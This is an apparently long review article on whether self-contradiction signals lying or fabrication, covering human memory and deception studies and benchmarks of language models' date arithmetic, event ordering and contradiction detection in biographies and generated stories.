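Longer gaps affect even yes-or-no answers. Southwick and colleagues asked 59 Gulf War veterans to complete a checklist of 19 experiences one month and two years after their return, according to a summary by ISTSS, a society for the study of traumatic stress. Fifty-two changed at least one answer. More than a third changed their answer on whether they had faced an extreme threat to their safety, and as many switched from yes to no as from no to yes. *Inconsistency in trauma reporting* cites two larger studies, one in which 63% of people reported their traumas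 inconsistently after six years and another in which 40% did so after twelve. The studies used different methods, so the lower figure doesn't mean that memory improved with time.

A contradiction can still be a sign that a particular detail may be wrong. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* reports an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details that stayed the same were 95% accurate, and those that appeared only the second time were 87% accurate. The few contradictory details were only 49% accurate, which is unsurprising because two conflicting answers can't both be right. An editor who finds contradictory dates in a memoir should therefore check those dates before doubting the rest of the book.

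### Whether liars contradict themselves more

A contradiction would still be good evidence of lying if liars contradicted themselves much more often than honest people. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and separates four ways a statement can be inconsistent. The effect size *g* is the difference between the average scores of liars and truth-tellers, in standard deviations. The last column converts *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the groups did not differ, this chance would be 50%.

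| What the researchers compared | *g* | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not statistically significant) | 61% |
| The statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

The top row is the closest to a timeline check. Its small difference came mainly from contradictions, which were rare. The data were only about twice as likely if liars were less consistent than if there were no difference. For two statements by the same person, the evidence favours no difference by almost ten to one. Only the comparison with outside evidence separated liars from truth-tellers well.

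According to the usual explanation, which Granhag and Strömwall proposed, a liar expects suspicion, prepares a story and tries to repeat it the same way each time. An honest person reconstructs the event from memory at each interview, so the account changes slightly. These tendencies roughly cancel out, and both groups end up about equally consistent. The explanation depends on how people remember and how hard they try to be believed, and it gives no estimate of how often a language model's fabrications contradict themselves.

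An interviewer can make repetition harder. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, had 24 people carry out innocent tasks and another 24 commit a mock crime. Everyone then had to convince an interviewer that they had done the innocent tasks. Before the interview, the liars could ask the experimenter anything about those tasks. They asked 215 questions, but only five were about peripheral details. The interviewer wanted quick answers about specifics, such as the colour of an office door. A week later, without warning, everyone had to answer the same questions again.

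This time the liars were less consistent, giving the same answer twice to 71% of the questions, compared with 89% for the truth-tellers. Surprisingly, the gap was wider for central details than for peripheral ones, perhaps because people remember an answer they had to invent on the spot. Classifying participants by consistency alone was correct for 69% of them, which was better than the interviewers' judgements (54%) but would still lead to many false accusations. The method also depends on questioning the speaker, and someone with only a printed life story can't ask about the office door.

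Masip and colleagues also compared the answers with the facts, which they knew because they had set up the tasks. Truth-tellers answered 84% of the questions correctly and liars 33%, and this measure classified all 48 people correctly.

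## How well models calculate, order and judge dates

Like Masip and colleagues, researchers who test language models on dates know the right answers in advance. Their results matter for timeline checks because a language model often does the checking. To find the problems in Margaret Ellery's biography, the model has to subtract 1921 from 1986, connect the year she qualified with the year she was born, and judge whether anyone could have become a doctor at 17.

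### Test questions and scores

TimeBench (2023) combines ten existing datasets, including 4,000 questions on date arithmetic and 1,446 conversations in which the model chooses a missing time expression. TRAM (Wang and Zhao, 2024) has 526,668 multiple-choice questions on ten topics, including the order of events and how long things usually take. Test of Time (2024) includes made-up events, with labels such as E15, that a model can't remember from its training text.

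Researchers usually divide questions about time into two types. Arithmetic items test calculation, such as adding days to a date, working out a duration or converting between time zones. Semantic items test whether a model understands how events relate in time, such as which came first. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) includes a task of each type. GPT-4o put two events in the right order 95% of the time, but scored only 45% on questions such as who was US president 2,130 days after 11 July 2007. (That date is 10 May 2013, so the answer is Barack Obama.) A model can get this question wrong because it miscalculates the date or because it doesn't know who held the post, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

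Some small, cheap models now find the older tests easy, at least in multiple-choice form. For *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), researchers in Isfahan, Oxford and Tehran reran three of them on seven models, including these four:

| Model | TRAM, multiple choice | TRAM, short answers | TimeDial (the conversations) | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 95% | 67% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 44% | 86% | 32% |
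| Phi-4 14B | 51% | 29% | 89% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 6% | 54% | 9% |

All four models did worse on TRAM when they had no answer options to choose from. Formatting explains part of the low Test of Time scores, because the official scoring program marks any answer it can't read as wrong. None of the seven models was a leading one in 2026, so the strongest models probably do better.

Harder questions produce larger gaps between models' scores. On *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the best score for time arithmetic was 77%. On its temporal sequences task, one model reached 68.5% and no other scored above 9.5%. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026) criticises Test of Time and similar tests for controlling difficulty only coarsely, which makes it hard to find the point where a model starts to fail. One simple way to find that point is to have the model sort longer and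 longer lists of events.

### Ordering events that a model can date

*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) examines how well models understand chronology because of a problem in finance. Analysts often test whether a model can predict share prices by giving it old news, but its training data may include what happened next. Telling the model to use only information from before 2016 can't help unless it can identify which information that is.

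To measure ordering separately from knowledge, the researchers first asked GPT-4.1, which answers without a long reasoning stage, to give the year of each event in a set of 20th-century events. They dropped every event it dated wrongly. They drew 100 of the remaining events, one for each year of the century, and gave the model shuffled lists of them to put in order, with 20 lists of each length.

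| Events in the list | Lists in exactly the right order | Pairs of events in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 94% |
| 20 | 0% | 93.5% |
| 50 | 0% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 83% |

The last column is converted from Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It shows how a model can have a good general sense of chronology and still fail every long list. Twenty events make 190 pairs, so an error rate of 6.5% leaves about 12 pairs in the wrong order. A single reversed pair can hide a contradiction from a timeline check or create a false one.

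GPT-4.1 had given the correct year for every event in these lists. But the prompt required it to return only the reordered list, so it could not write the years down before sorting. Spacing the events further apart, with many gaps of 50 years or more, helped only a little. The model then ordered 55% of five-event lists and 20% of ten-event lists exactly, but still no list of 15 or more events.

To compare GPT-4.1 with reasoning models, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman switched to having them sort US presidents by when they took office. They excluded Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive, leaving 43 names. GPT-4.1 ordered 87% of five-name lists exactly, but only 10% of twenty-name lists. It also omitted names from 42 of the 200 lists and added extra presidents to 64. Its ordering improved again as the lists approached the full 43, which suggests that it was partly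 reproducing a memorised sequence.

GPT-5 made no ordering errors at any list length when the researchers set its reasoning effort to medium or high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also perfect with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering. At low effort, GPT-5 got one list wrong. GPT-5 at minimal effort and Claude without extended thinking both failed long lists about as often as GPT-4.1. In a trial where the researchers inspected Claude's reasoning, it wrote out the terms of office, marked the names that weren't on the list, and then gave the order.

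The 45% and the perfect scores come from different tests, since only GPT-4.1 had to sort the mixed historical events. Presidents are easier to sort because American writing repeats their order so often. The comparison between two settings of the same model is fairer, and it suggests that the models mainly lacked room to work through the task. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so reasoning models probably no longer have difficulty sorting a short list of known dates.

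A checker reading a family history also has to pick out the events that belong to one person before it can compare their dates. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested a similar skill by asking models to list the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia in order of office. GPT-4.1 never picked the right 15 names in 100 attempts, and it always included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, who were born in Pennsylvania and New York. Claude picked the right names twice without extended thinking and 98 times with it. GPT-5 at medium effort succeeded all 100 times. The earlier screening had covered years of office but not birthplaces, so GPT-4.1 may not have learned some of them. Claude had evidently learned them, but it rarely picked the right names without extended thinking.

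### Judging what could have happened

GPT-4.1 did better at spotting anachronisms. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman paired presidents with activities such as flying in an aeroplane or using generative AI, and asked whether each president could have done the activity in office. They meant to leave out borderline cases, in which a technology existed but hadn't yet reached the White House. In batches of 6 and 20 statements, GPT-4.1 answered 98.2% to 99.8% correctly.

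Several of its errors involved early technology. It accepted that John Quincy Adams could have appeared in a photograph as president, although he left office in 1829 and practical photography dates from 1839. It wrongly rejected the same claim about Zachary Taylor, who took office in 1849. More surprisingly, it accepted that George W. Bush and Barack Obama could have used generative AI as president.

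At least one supposed error looks like a mistake in the answer key. The researchers marked GPT-4.1 wrong for saying that Ulysses S. Grant could not have used the White House telephone. By their own account, the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after Grant left office.

A second experiment tested whether groups of two, three or four presidents had all been alive at the same time. The rule is simple. Their lives overlapped if the last of them to be born arrived before the first of them died:

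latest year of birth ≤ earliest year of death

Rutherford B. Hayes died in 1893 and Dwight D. Eisenhower was born in 1890, so their lives overlapped. These are GPT-4.1's results for batches in which all six groups had overlapped or none had:

| Presidents in the group | Correct when their lives overlapped | Correct when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 95.5% |

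As the groups grew, the model became much more likely to deny real overlaps, which would be false alarms in a timeline check. Suppose a collection of memoirs describes 1,000 gatherings of four people, of which 50 are impossible. A checker with the error rates in the bottom row would flag 48 of the impossible gatherings and 357 of the 950 possible ones, so only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Ravichander and colleagues' test of invented meetings, such as one between Nietzsche and James Watt, couldn't have revealed this weakness because every meeting in it was impossible.

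Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman attribute the decline to the difficulty of comparing several timelines at once rather than to gaps in knowledge. That may be right, but they describe screening the model only on years of office, while a group of four requires eight birth and death years. Reasoning before answering may matter here too. In an earlier version of the test, about whether two people could have exchanged letters, GPT-4.1 first answered that Hayes and Eisenhower couldn't have met, then identified the overlap in their lifetimes from 1890 to 1893 and concluded that a meeting was possible but implausible. The researchers didn't run the anachronism tests on reasoning models, so they didn't measure how much extended reasoning would help.

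Models can also reject a date that makes a question unanswerable. Zhu and colleagues asked, for example, who was president of the United States on 1 December 1712, when the country didn't exist. The correct reply was "Unknown", and GPT-4o gave it for 98% of dates that were too early and 99% of those too far in the future. Llama 3 70B gave it for 75% and 29%, respectively.

### Combined conditions, calendars and boundary dates

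A contradiction like Colin Ashby's appears only when a checker combines several claims. *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (Wang and Dong, 2026) tested models on problems that combine conditions in this way. One such problem might be to find a Friday the 13th that fell in a Chinese Year of the Horse while Jimmy Carter was US president. The only Year of the Horse in Carter's term began in February 1978, so Friday 13 January 1978 is a few weeks too early and the answer is 13 October 1978.

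Without tools, GPT-5 solved 55% of the 600 puzzles, and none of the other 12 models from 2025 solved more than 37%. Wang and Dong then replaced each reference to an event or a presidency with its actual dates. GPT-5's score rose to 85%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 35% to 63%. Supplying the dates thus eliminated about two thirds of GPT-5's failures. The puzzles are not easy for people either, since one of the researchers tried 30 of the originals with a web browser and got about 80% right.

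A contradictory account is equivalent to a puzzle with no solution. Wang and Dong excluded such puzzles because many contained an obvious clash, for example between two months, and even small models got them right easily. That is encouraging for errors like Ellery's age at retirement, which can be caught using only two dates and an age. It is less informative about stories like Ashby's, where the clash is harder to see.

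The way dates are written also affects accuracy. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language. They wrote the dates in four ways in each language, some using the Islamic (Hijri) or Chinese lunar calendar. The models had to answer without showing any working. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, got 64% right in English and 46% in Hausa, while Qwen 3 4B fell from 55% to 9%.

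One likely cause is the way models divide text into tokens. Gemma splits the Hausa date "Oktoba 10, 2034" into single digits and cuts the name of the month into three pieces. The more a model broke up Hausa dates, the worse it did at date arithmetic (a correlation of −0.97). In English the correlation was only −0.17, perhaps because models see so many English dates in training that they learn to put the pieces back together. English scores depended more on how models represent time internally, and were higher if a simple linear formula could recover the date from a model's internal state (a correlation of 0.77).

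Unfamiliar calendars can also cause false alarms. The Hijri year is about 11 days shorter than the solar year, so a man who is 66 by the Hijri calendar is about 64 by the Gregorian one. A checker that overlooks this will report a two-year error in a true account.

Models also have trouble with facts that hold only for a limited period. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) collected 2,003 such facts, such as the basketball player Jimmy Butler playing for the Chicago Bulls from 2011 to 2017. For each fact, they compared the probability a model assigned to the answer ("Chicago Bulls") when the question gave a date inside the period with the probability when the date was outside it. The five best of 18 models favoured the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons, but even the best model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts.

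The errors clustered near the edges of the period. The researchers looked at facts for which a model got at least 95% of comparisons right, and measured how far its remaining errors were from the middle of the period. In 72% of cases the distance was less than the length of the period, although only about a ninth of the wrong dates they tried were that close. For a presidency from 2009 to 2017, the other 28% would be dates before 2005 or after 2021, a mistake that someone who knows when the president served wouldn't make.

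The most reliable models often got every comparison right for a fact when the dates were whole years, but made mistakes when the questions named a month or a day in those same years. They failed 38% of the time across all such changes of precision.

All 18 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study measures probabilities instead of written answers, so the 6% is weak evidence of what a current reasoning model would write. The clustering matters more for timeline checks, because models confuse nearby dates most often, and a fabricated career is more likely to put someone in a job two years after the company closed than a century after.

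### Why practice on one test doesn't help with another

Time Puzzles suggested that GPT-5 had more trouble supplying the facts than combining them. *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by training models. If all arithmetic items draw on the same skill, training a model on the arithmetic items in Test of Time should also improve its results on those in TRAM.

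They divided both tests into arithmetic and semantic halves and trained six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on each of the four halves separately. During training, a model wrote several answers to each question, and the training method reinforced the correct ones. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on new questions from the same half rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points. On the same type of question in the other test, it changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points. Earlier studies had found that gains from this kind of training carry over between mathematics tests.

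In one apparent exception, training on TRAM's arithmetic half raised scores on its semantic half by 11.1 points. Abbood and colleagues read the answers and found that the gain came largely from answer format. Both halves use the same multiple-choice template, and the models had learned to state their choice in a form the scoring program could parse.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the demands of each question on 18 scales, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. Quantitative reasoning was the single highest demand in only 15 of 8,530 training questions, and logical reasoning in only one. Training improved the models most on everyday knowledge, knowledge of the social sciences and verbal comprehension, even when the researchers had picked training questions for their quantitative or logical demands.

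Abbood and colleagues then trained the models on 428 difficult reasoning problems unrelated to time. The models became better at quantitative and logical reasoning, but their average accuracy on temporal questions barely changed, falling by 0.06 points. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks mostly measure whether a model remembers how time usually works. This is plausible because TRAM's arithmetic half covers typical durations and frequencies, such as how long a wedding usually lasts, which can't be calculated.

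The ratings depend on which model makes them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave the same questions much lower scores for everyday knowledge, although the gains in knowledge still exceeded those in reasoning. The transfer experiment compares only two benchmarks, and their answer formats differ. Larger models may also transfer more of what they learn, since a model with 32 billion parameters gained 3.7 points on the arithmetic half of Test of Time after training on the arithmetic half of TRAM.

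*AnachroBench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge the historical consistency of pictures, also suggests that missing knowledge causes some errors. On 84 hard pairs, GPT-4o's score rose from 11% to 93% when the researchers named the object in question and gave the period when it was invented or came into wide use. Llama 3.2 11B stayed at 5%, so some models can't use such dates even when they are given them.

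If scores depend so much on knowledge, a checker that does well on famous events may still miss problems in an obscure person's biography. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested averaged 80 out of 100 when recalling who led a country in a given period. The average was 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for other organisations.

### Finding the question in a text

In all these tests, the researchers told the model that it was being asked about time. In a typical example from *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the model has to decide whether a sentence contains anachronistic elements. The sentence describes a man called Ralph speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The model is told what kind of fault to look for and has only one sentence to search.

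A model checking a biography gets much less help than one answering a test question, because it has to find the dates that need comparing. Ellery's case could be written as a test question about how old someone born in 1921 could be in 1986. In the biography, her birth year is in the first sentence and her age at retirement is in the last, and the model has to notice that they should agree. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with length, from 45 pairs for ten dated claims to 1,225 for fifty.

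Models trained on templated questions about time can do much worse when the wording is more natural. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* introduces questions about clock time, including daylight saving, when one minute after 1:59 can be 3:00. Small models trained on 60,011 questions that a program had generated from templates answered 75% to 87% of new template questions correctly, but only 37% to 45% of 500 questions in more natural wording.

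Confident text can also mislead a model about time. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests models, including GPT-5 and Claude, on documents that change over the years. The best score on multiple-choice questions was 92%, but no model scored above 28% on questions built around a false premise, because the models accepted the premise. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models about the past holder of a post and added an accurate passage about the current one. The scores of five models fell by 48% on average, although the passage often gave its date. These results are worrying for timeline checks, since a fabricated biography consists of confident statements that the checker must doubt.

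Reasoning models may not apply their full ability unless someone asks for it. GPT-5's perfect ordering came from tests in which the researchers had fixed its reasoning effort in advance. ChatGPT chose between a quick reply and longer reasoning by itself, and Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman point out that it might not use longer reasoning for an ordering task that seems simple. Someone who pasted in a biography and asked for help with the style, without mentioning dates, could have received a quick reply from a mode that sorted presidents about as badly as GPT-4.1.

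## Finding and counting contradictions in stories

Stories resemble biographies more than test questions do, because a checker has to read the whole text and work out which claims to compare. Researchers plant contradictions in stories to see how many a checker finds. They also run checkers on stories written by models to estimate how often those stories contradict themselves.

### Planting an error in an old story

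*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) presents a test called FlawedFictions, built from fairy tales, myths and historical fiction. It covers continuity errors, statements that must be false if the rest of the story is true. Recognizing some of these errors requires general knowledge. In *Citizen Kane*, for example, reporters try to find out what Kane's dying word meant, although he died alone and nobody could have heard it.

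To plant an error, the researchers had GPT-4o split a story into three acts and list facts that the first act establishes. They kept only moderately important facts, because reversing a trivial fact changes nothing and reversing a central one makes the story nonsensical. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the story as if one of these facts were false. Finally, the researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

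One story describes refugees on a road in Flanders on a late October afternoon. In the altered version, they later walk through morning mist under blooming branches, so both the time of day and the season are wrong. Many planted errors have nothing to do with time. In another story, for example, Sir Launcelot is gentle and generous to his rivals at first but hungry for personal glory by the end.

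Joining the two versions doesn't always produce a contradiction, since the rewritten acts may still be compatible with the original fact. The researchers therefore showed GPT-4o the changed lines five times and kept a story only if it flagged an error at least four times. At least three people then judged each remaining story by majority vote. They rejected about 30% of them, even though GPT-4o had been shown where to look and had almost always given the same answer.

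The final test has 414 stories averaging 731 words, half of them altered. A harder set contains 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, 97 of them altered. Paid readers checked only a third of these, and one of the researchers checked the rest.

### How people and models did

Nine undergraduates studying English read 50 of the short stories, with three answering for each story. They correctly judged whether a story contained an error 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, also scored 76% but made different mistakes. The table shows the share of stories each reader flagged. The figures for original stories are calculated from the published precision and recall.

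| Reader | Short, altered | Short, original | Long, altered | Long, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English students | 64% | 12% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 77% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a verifier | 63% | 15% | 49% | 31% |
| o1 | 42% | 2% | 29% | 9% |

The students missed more errors than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but raised far fewer false alarms. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was even more cautious. Adding a verifier made Claude's results similar to the students'. The verifier is a second copy of Claude that judges each reported error and has the first copy try again if it disagrees.

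On the longer stories, which are still shorter than many magazine articles, o1 had the highest accuracy, at 61%. Answering "no error" every time would have scored 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56% because it reported errors in almost two thirds of the original stories as well as in most of the altered ones.

Extra reasoning had helped models a lot in sorting presidents, but it made little difference to o1 on short stories, where the model scored 71% at low effort, 70% at medium and 69% at high. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini improved from 55% to 63% because it caught more of the planted errors, though it also raised more false alarms on the original stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 66% to 73% with extended thinking, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Sclar and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept defending it. All these models are old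 now, so the results are weak evidence of what reasoning does for current ones.

In the same study, a simple program that compared sentences two at a time, without context, flagged every altered short story but also about nine in ten of the originals. It located the planted error in only 2% of the altered stories. Two sentences that seem to contradict each other in isolation are often compatible once the reader knows what happened between them.

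### What models mistook for errors

One false alarm involved the timeline of *Sleeping Beauty*. The princess sleeps for a hundred years. When the prince arrives, a countryman tells him that he heard about her about fifty years ago from his father, who had heard about her from the grandfather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with its verifier, flagged a contradiction between the fifty years and the hundred. It had counted the fifty years from the start of her sleep, but they run from the countryman's conversation with his father, when she had already been asleep for decades.

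Models also had trouble with characters who don't tell the truth. In a Norwegian tale, a traveller's bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's house. A year later, Halvor tells a troll that he still has his "big cat" at home and that it now has seven kittens. Claude reported a contradiction about who owned the bear, but Halvor was bluffing. A biography that quotes a boastful or forgetful relative could cause the same false alarm.

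Other mistakes came from careless counting or ignoring the conventions of fairy tales. In one story, a widow had lost seven sons and lived with a young one, and GPT-4o flagged the surviving son as someone who should be dead. In another, Claude flagged the appearance of a dog's ghost in court, but not the dog's ability to talk. The students rarely made mistakes like these and usually went wrong by overlooking a detail.

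When people reviewed 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported in original stories, they agreed with eight. They also agreed with four of the 17 that o3-mini had reported. The researchers left these stories out of the final scores.

### Summaries and modern retellings

Sclar and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its verifier to look for errors in model-written text. They had several models summarise 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, and retell the 207 original short stories in a modern setting.

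The detector flagged 14% of the original short stories. For the models' retellings, the rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 53% for GPT-4o-mini. The detector flagged 31% of the full-length originals and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, which was the lowest rate for any model's summaries.

These percentages combine real errors with false alarms, and they leave out the errors that the detector missed. If *p* is the true share of flawed stories, the detector flags 63% of that share and about 14% of the rest:

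share flagged = 0.63 × *p* + 0.14 × (1 − *p*)

Setting the left side to 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini's retellings gives *p* ≈ 0.80. For Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings, *p* is about 0.27, the same as the share flagged, because missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out. The calculation assumes that the detector works as well on accidental errors as on planted ones.

The comparison for summaries probably understates the increase. In the benchmark, Claude with its verifier wrongly flagged 31% of long stories but only 15% of short ones. The 31% rate for the originals may therefore be mostly false alarms caused by their length, and a 1,000-word summary should cause fewer.

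Many of the errors in summaries came from omissions. In one tale, a dragon is in the middle of a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary mentioned the sleep and the chase but not the brothers. In a summary by GPT-4o-mini, a merchant sells the same cat three times because the model left out that the cat returned to the ship after every sale. The remaining details in these passages are true to the original stories. An apparent contradiction in a biography could likewise come from careless shortening, even if the model invented nothing.

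### A checker for stories written to order

FlawedFictions mostly tests whether a model can tell that a story contains an error. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) aimed to list every error in much longer texts. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. One is for a story about a dog that has to give up table scraps because of pancreatitis.

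The checker uses o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, and works in four stages. It extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, records the quotations and the reason for each contradiction, and writes a report in a standard format. It looks for 19 kinds of error in five categories. The category "Timeline & Plot Logic" has six:

| Kind of error | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|
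| Absolute time | Conflicting dates, weekdays or seasons |
| Duration | Conflicting lengths for the same journey or event; ages that don't match the time passed |
| Simultaneity | A person or object in two places at once |
| Causeless effect | A skill, object or outcome that appears without any preparation |
| Causal logic | An effect that breaks the story's own rules of cause and effect |
| Abandoned plot element | An important mystery or goal that the story never returns to |

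This category doesn't quite match what a timeline check covers. It includes forgotten subplots, which are bad storytelling but not contradictions. The checker can also file a wrong age or an impossible order of dates under "quantitative mismatches", in a different category, so Margaret Ellery's retirement at 71 might not count as a timeline error.

To validate the checker, Li and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors, with 200 errors in each category. Two professional web novelists looked for the same errors.

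| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, temporal errors | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Writers, temporal errors | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Checker, all errors | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Writers, all errors | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

The checker found three times as many temporal errors as the average writer, but the writers' results probably show how much people miss when they read fast, not the best they can do. The writers earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. If they worked eight hours a day, they had less than five minutes per story, including the time to copy out both quotations for every error. The students in the FlawedFictions study earned five dollars for a short story that the researchers expected to take 15 minutes, and they flagged 64% of the altered stories, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

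### Timeline errors in generated stories

Li and colleagues then ran the checker on stories from a wide range of models. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Timeline errors per 10,000 words | Average story length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.024 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.128 | 8,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.129 | 3,724 |
| Grok 4 | 0.222 | 2,765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.440 | 1,241 |

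At these rates, the checker reported roughly one timeline error for every 45 stories by GPT-5 and one for every nine by Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o wrote much shorter stories than requested. It averaged 0.09 errors of all kinds per story, the same as GPT-5, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long. *ConWriter* (2026), a later project that uses the same checker, notes that a model that writes much less than requested can look more consistent than it is, even when the error count is adjusted for length.

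Contradictory dates tended to be far apart. On average, the original date or season came 23% of the way through the story and the conflicting one 49% of the way through. The average gap was 30% of the story's length, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story, whereas accidental switches between "I" and "she" came within about 5% of the story's length. The gap for GPT-5 averaged 48%, but it made so few timeline errors that this figure must come from a handful of cases.

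The models also seemed less certain when they made errors. Li and colleagues measured this with entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the candidates have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

The entropy of a model's next-token probabilities is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when two tokens split it equally. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, entropy averaged 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in passages with errors, an increase of 19%. For a larger Qwen3 model, the increase was 12%.

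Li and colleagues suggest using high entropy as an early warning, so that a system stops and checks what it is writing. That may work, but they compare the errors with whole stories, which are full of predictable words such as "the" and "of". Years, ages and names are harder to predict even when they are right. A fairer test would compare wrong dates with correct dates, since a warning that goes off at every date isn't much use. Readers who have only the finished text can't measure entropy.

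### How far to trust the counts

A checker that misses errors makes the count too low, and false alarms push it up. If we know the precision and recall, we can correct for both:

true errors = reported errors × precision / recall

In the validation, the checker raised 147 temporal alarms, 120 of them correct, and there were 200 errors to find. The correction therefore multiplies the reported number by 200/147, or about 1.36, which would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 0.128 to about 0.17 per 10,000 words.

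This correction works only if the checker performs the same way on ordinary stories, which is doubtful because precision depends on how many errors there are to find. The validation stories averaged one planted temporal error each, and the checker raised 27 alarms that matched no planted error, about one for every seven stories. If it had raised false alarms that often in GPT-5's stories, it would have reported about six times as many timeline errors as it did. Either it raised fewer false alarms there, or some of the 27 were real errors that the Qwen3 model had made by accident.

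Some of the examples Li and colleagues chose to illustrate the checker also look like false alarms. As with *Sleeping Beauty*, the checker appears to have mistaken which moment a phrase refers to. In one example, a narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later tells somebody it has been about six years. The checker treated this as ten years of hitchhiking against six. But the decade dates the start of the hitchhiking to around 1990, so both statements are true if the conversation took place in about 1996. In another, a musician lives beneath a ruined opera house and remembers a night when it was full of excitement. The checker reported a contradiction, although the building could easily have fallen into ruin after that night.

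In a more convincing example, a box is labelled "Donations – 1983", but a woman called Caroline recalls that her grandmother gave away its contents when Caroline was in middle school. The checker dated this to the late 1970s. The sentence about middle school contains no year, so the checker had to infer the date from Caroline's age.

Recall is just as uncertain, because planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones. A model told to plant an error will often write two sentences that plainly contradict each other, while a reader may notice an accidental error only by combining several passages, as with Caroline's school years.

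*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) provides good evidence for this difference. Wan and Chen inserted 120 pairs of openly contradictory statements into model-written stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro look for errors. It reported all 120, even when the two statements were about 100,000 words apart. In whole stories with no planted errors, however, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and only 9.3 in stories five times as long. Wan and Chen conclude that it couldn't list everything in such a long text. When they asked only about errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, it reported them at about the same rate in the longest stories as in those of 20,000 words.

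The same study shows how much depends on the instructions. In one trial, the researchers told the judge to report errors after a marker but left the marker out of the stories. They then added it and ran the judge again on the same 20 stories. They checked every alarm by hand and found that the faulty version had caught about 38% of the errors that either run revealed, while the corrected version had caught about 91%. Precision hardly changed.

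### Results for 2026 models

Wan and Chen also applied their version of the test to GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI. When the model wrote a story of about 10,000 words in one go, the judge counted 3.10 timeline and plot errors per 10,000 words, about 130 times the rate Li and colleagues gave for GPT-5.

The judge, the prompt and the counting method all changed, so these results don't show that newer models are worse at keeping a timeline. The released ConStory-Bench code counts how many of the 19 kinds of error appear in a story, so three wrong durations count as one, whereas Wan and Chen counted every reported contradiction. The difference in counting explains only a small part of the gap, since counting by kind would have lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's total for all categories from 8.0 to 5.4.

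The new judge also over-reported contradictions. When the researchers inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements, it flagged six as the kind of contradiction being tested. It tended to list a single planted error under about four different kinds, which inflates the count. Only about 1.5 of the 3.10 contradictions per 10,000 words concerned dates, durations or people in two places at once. The rest were unexplained events, faulty causes and forgotten subplots.

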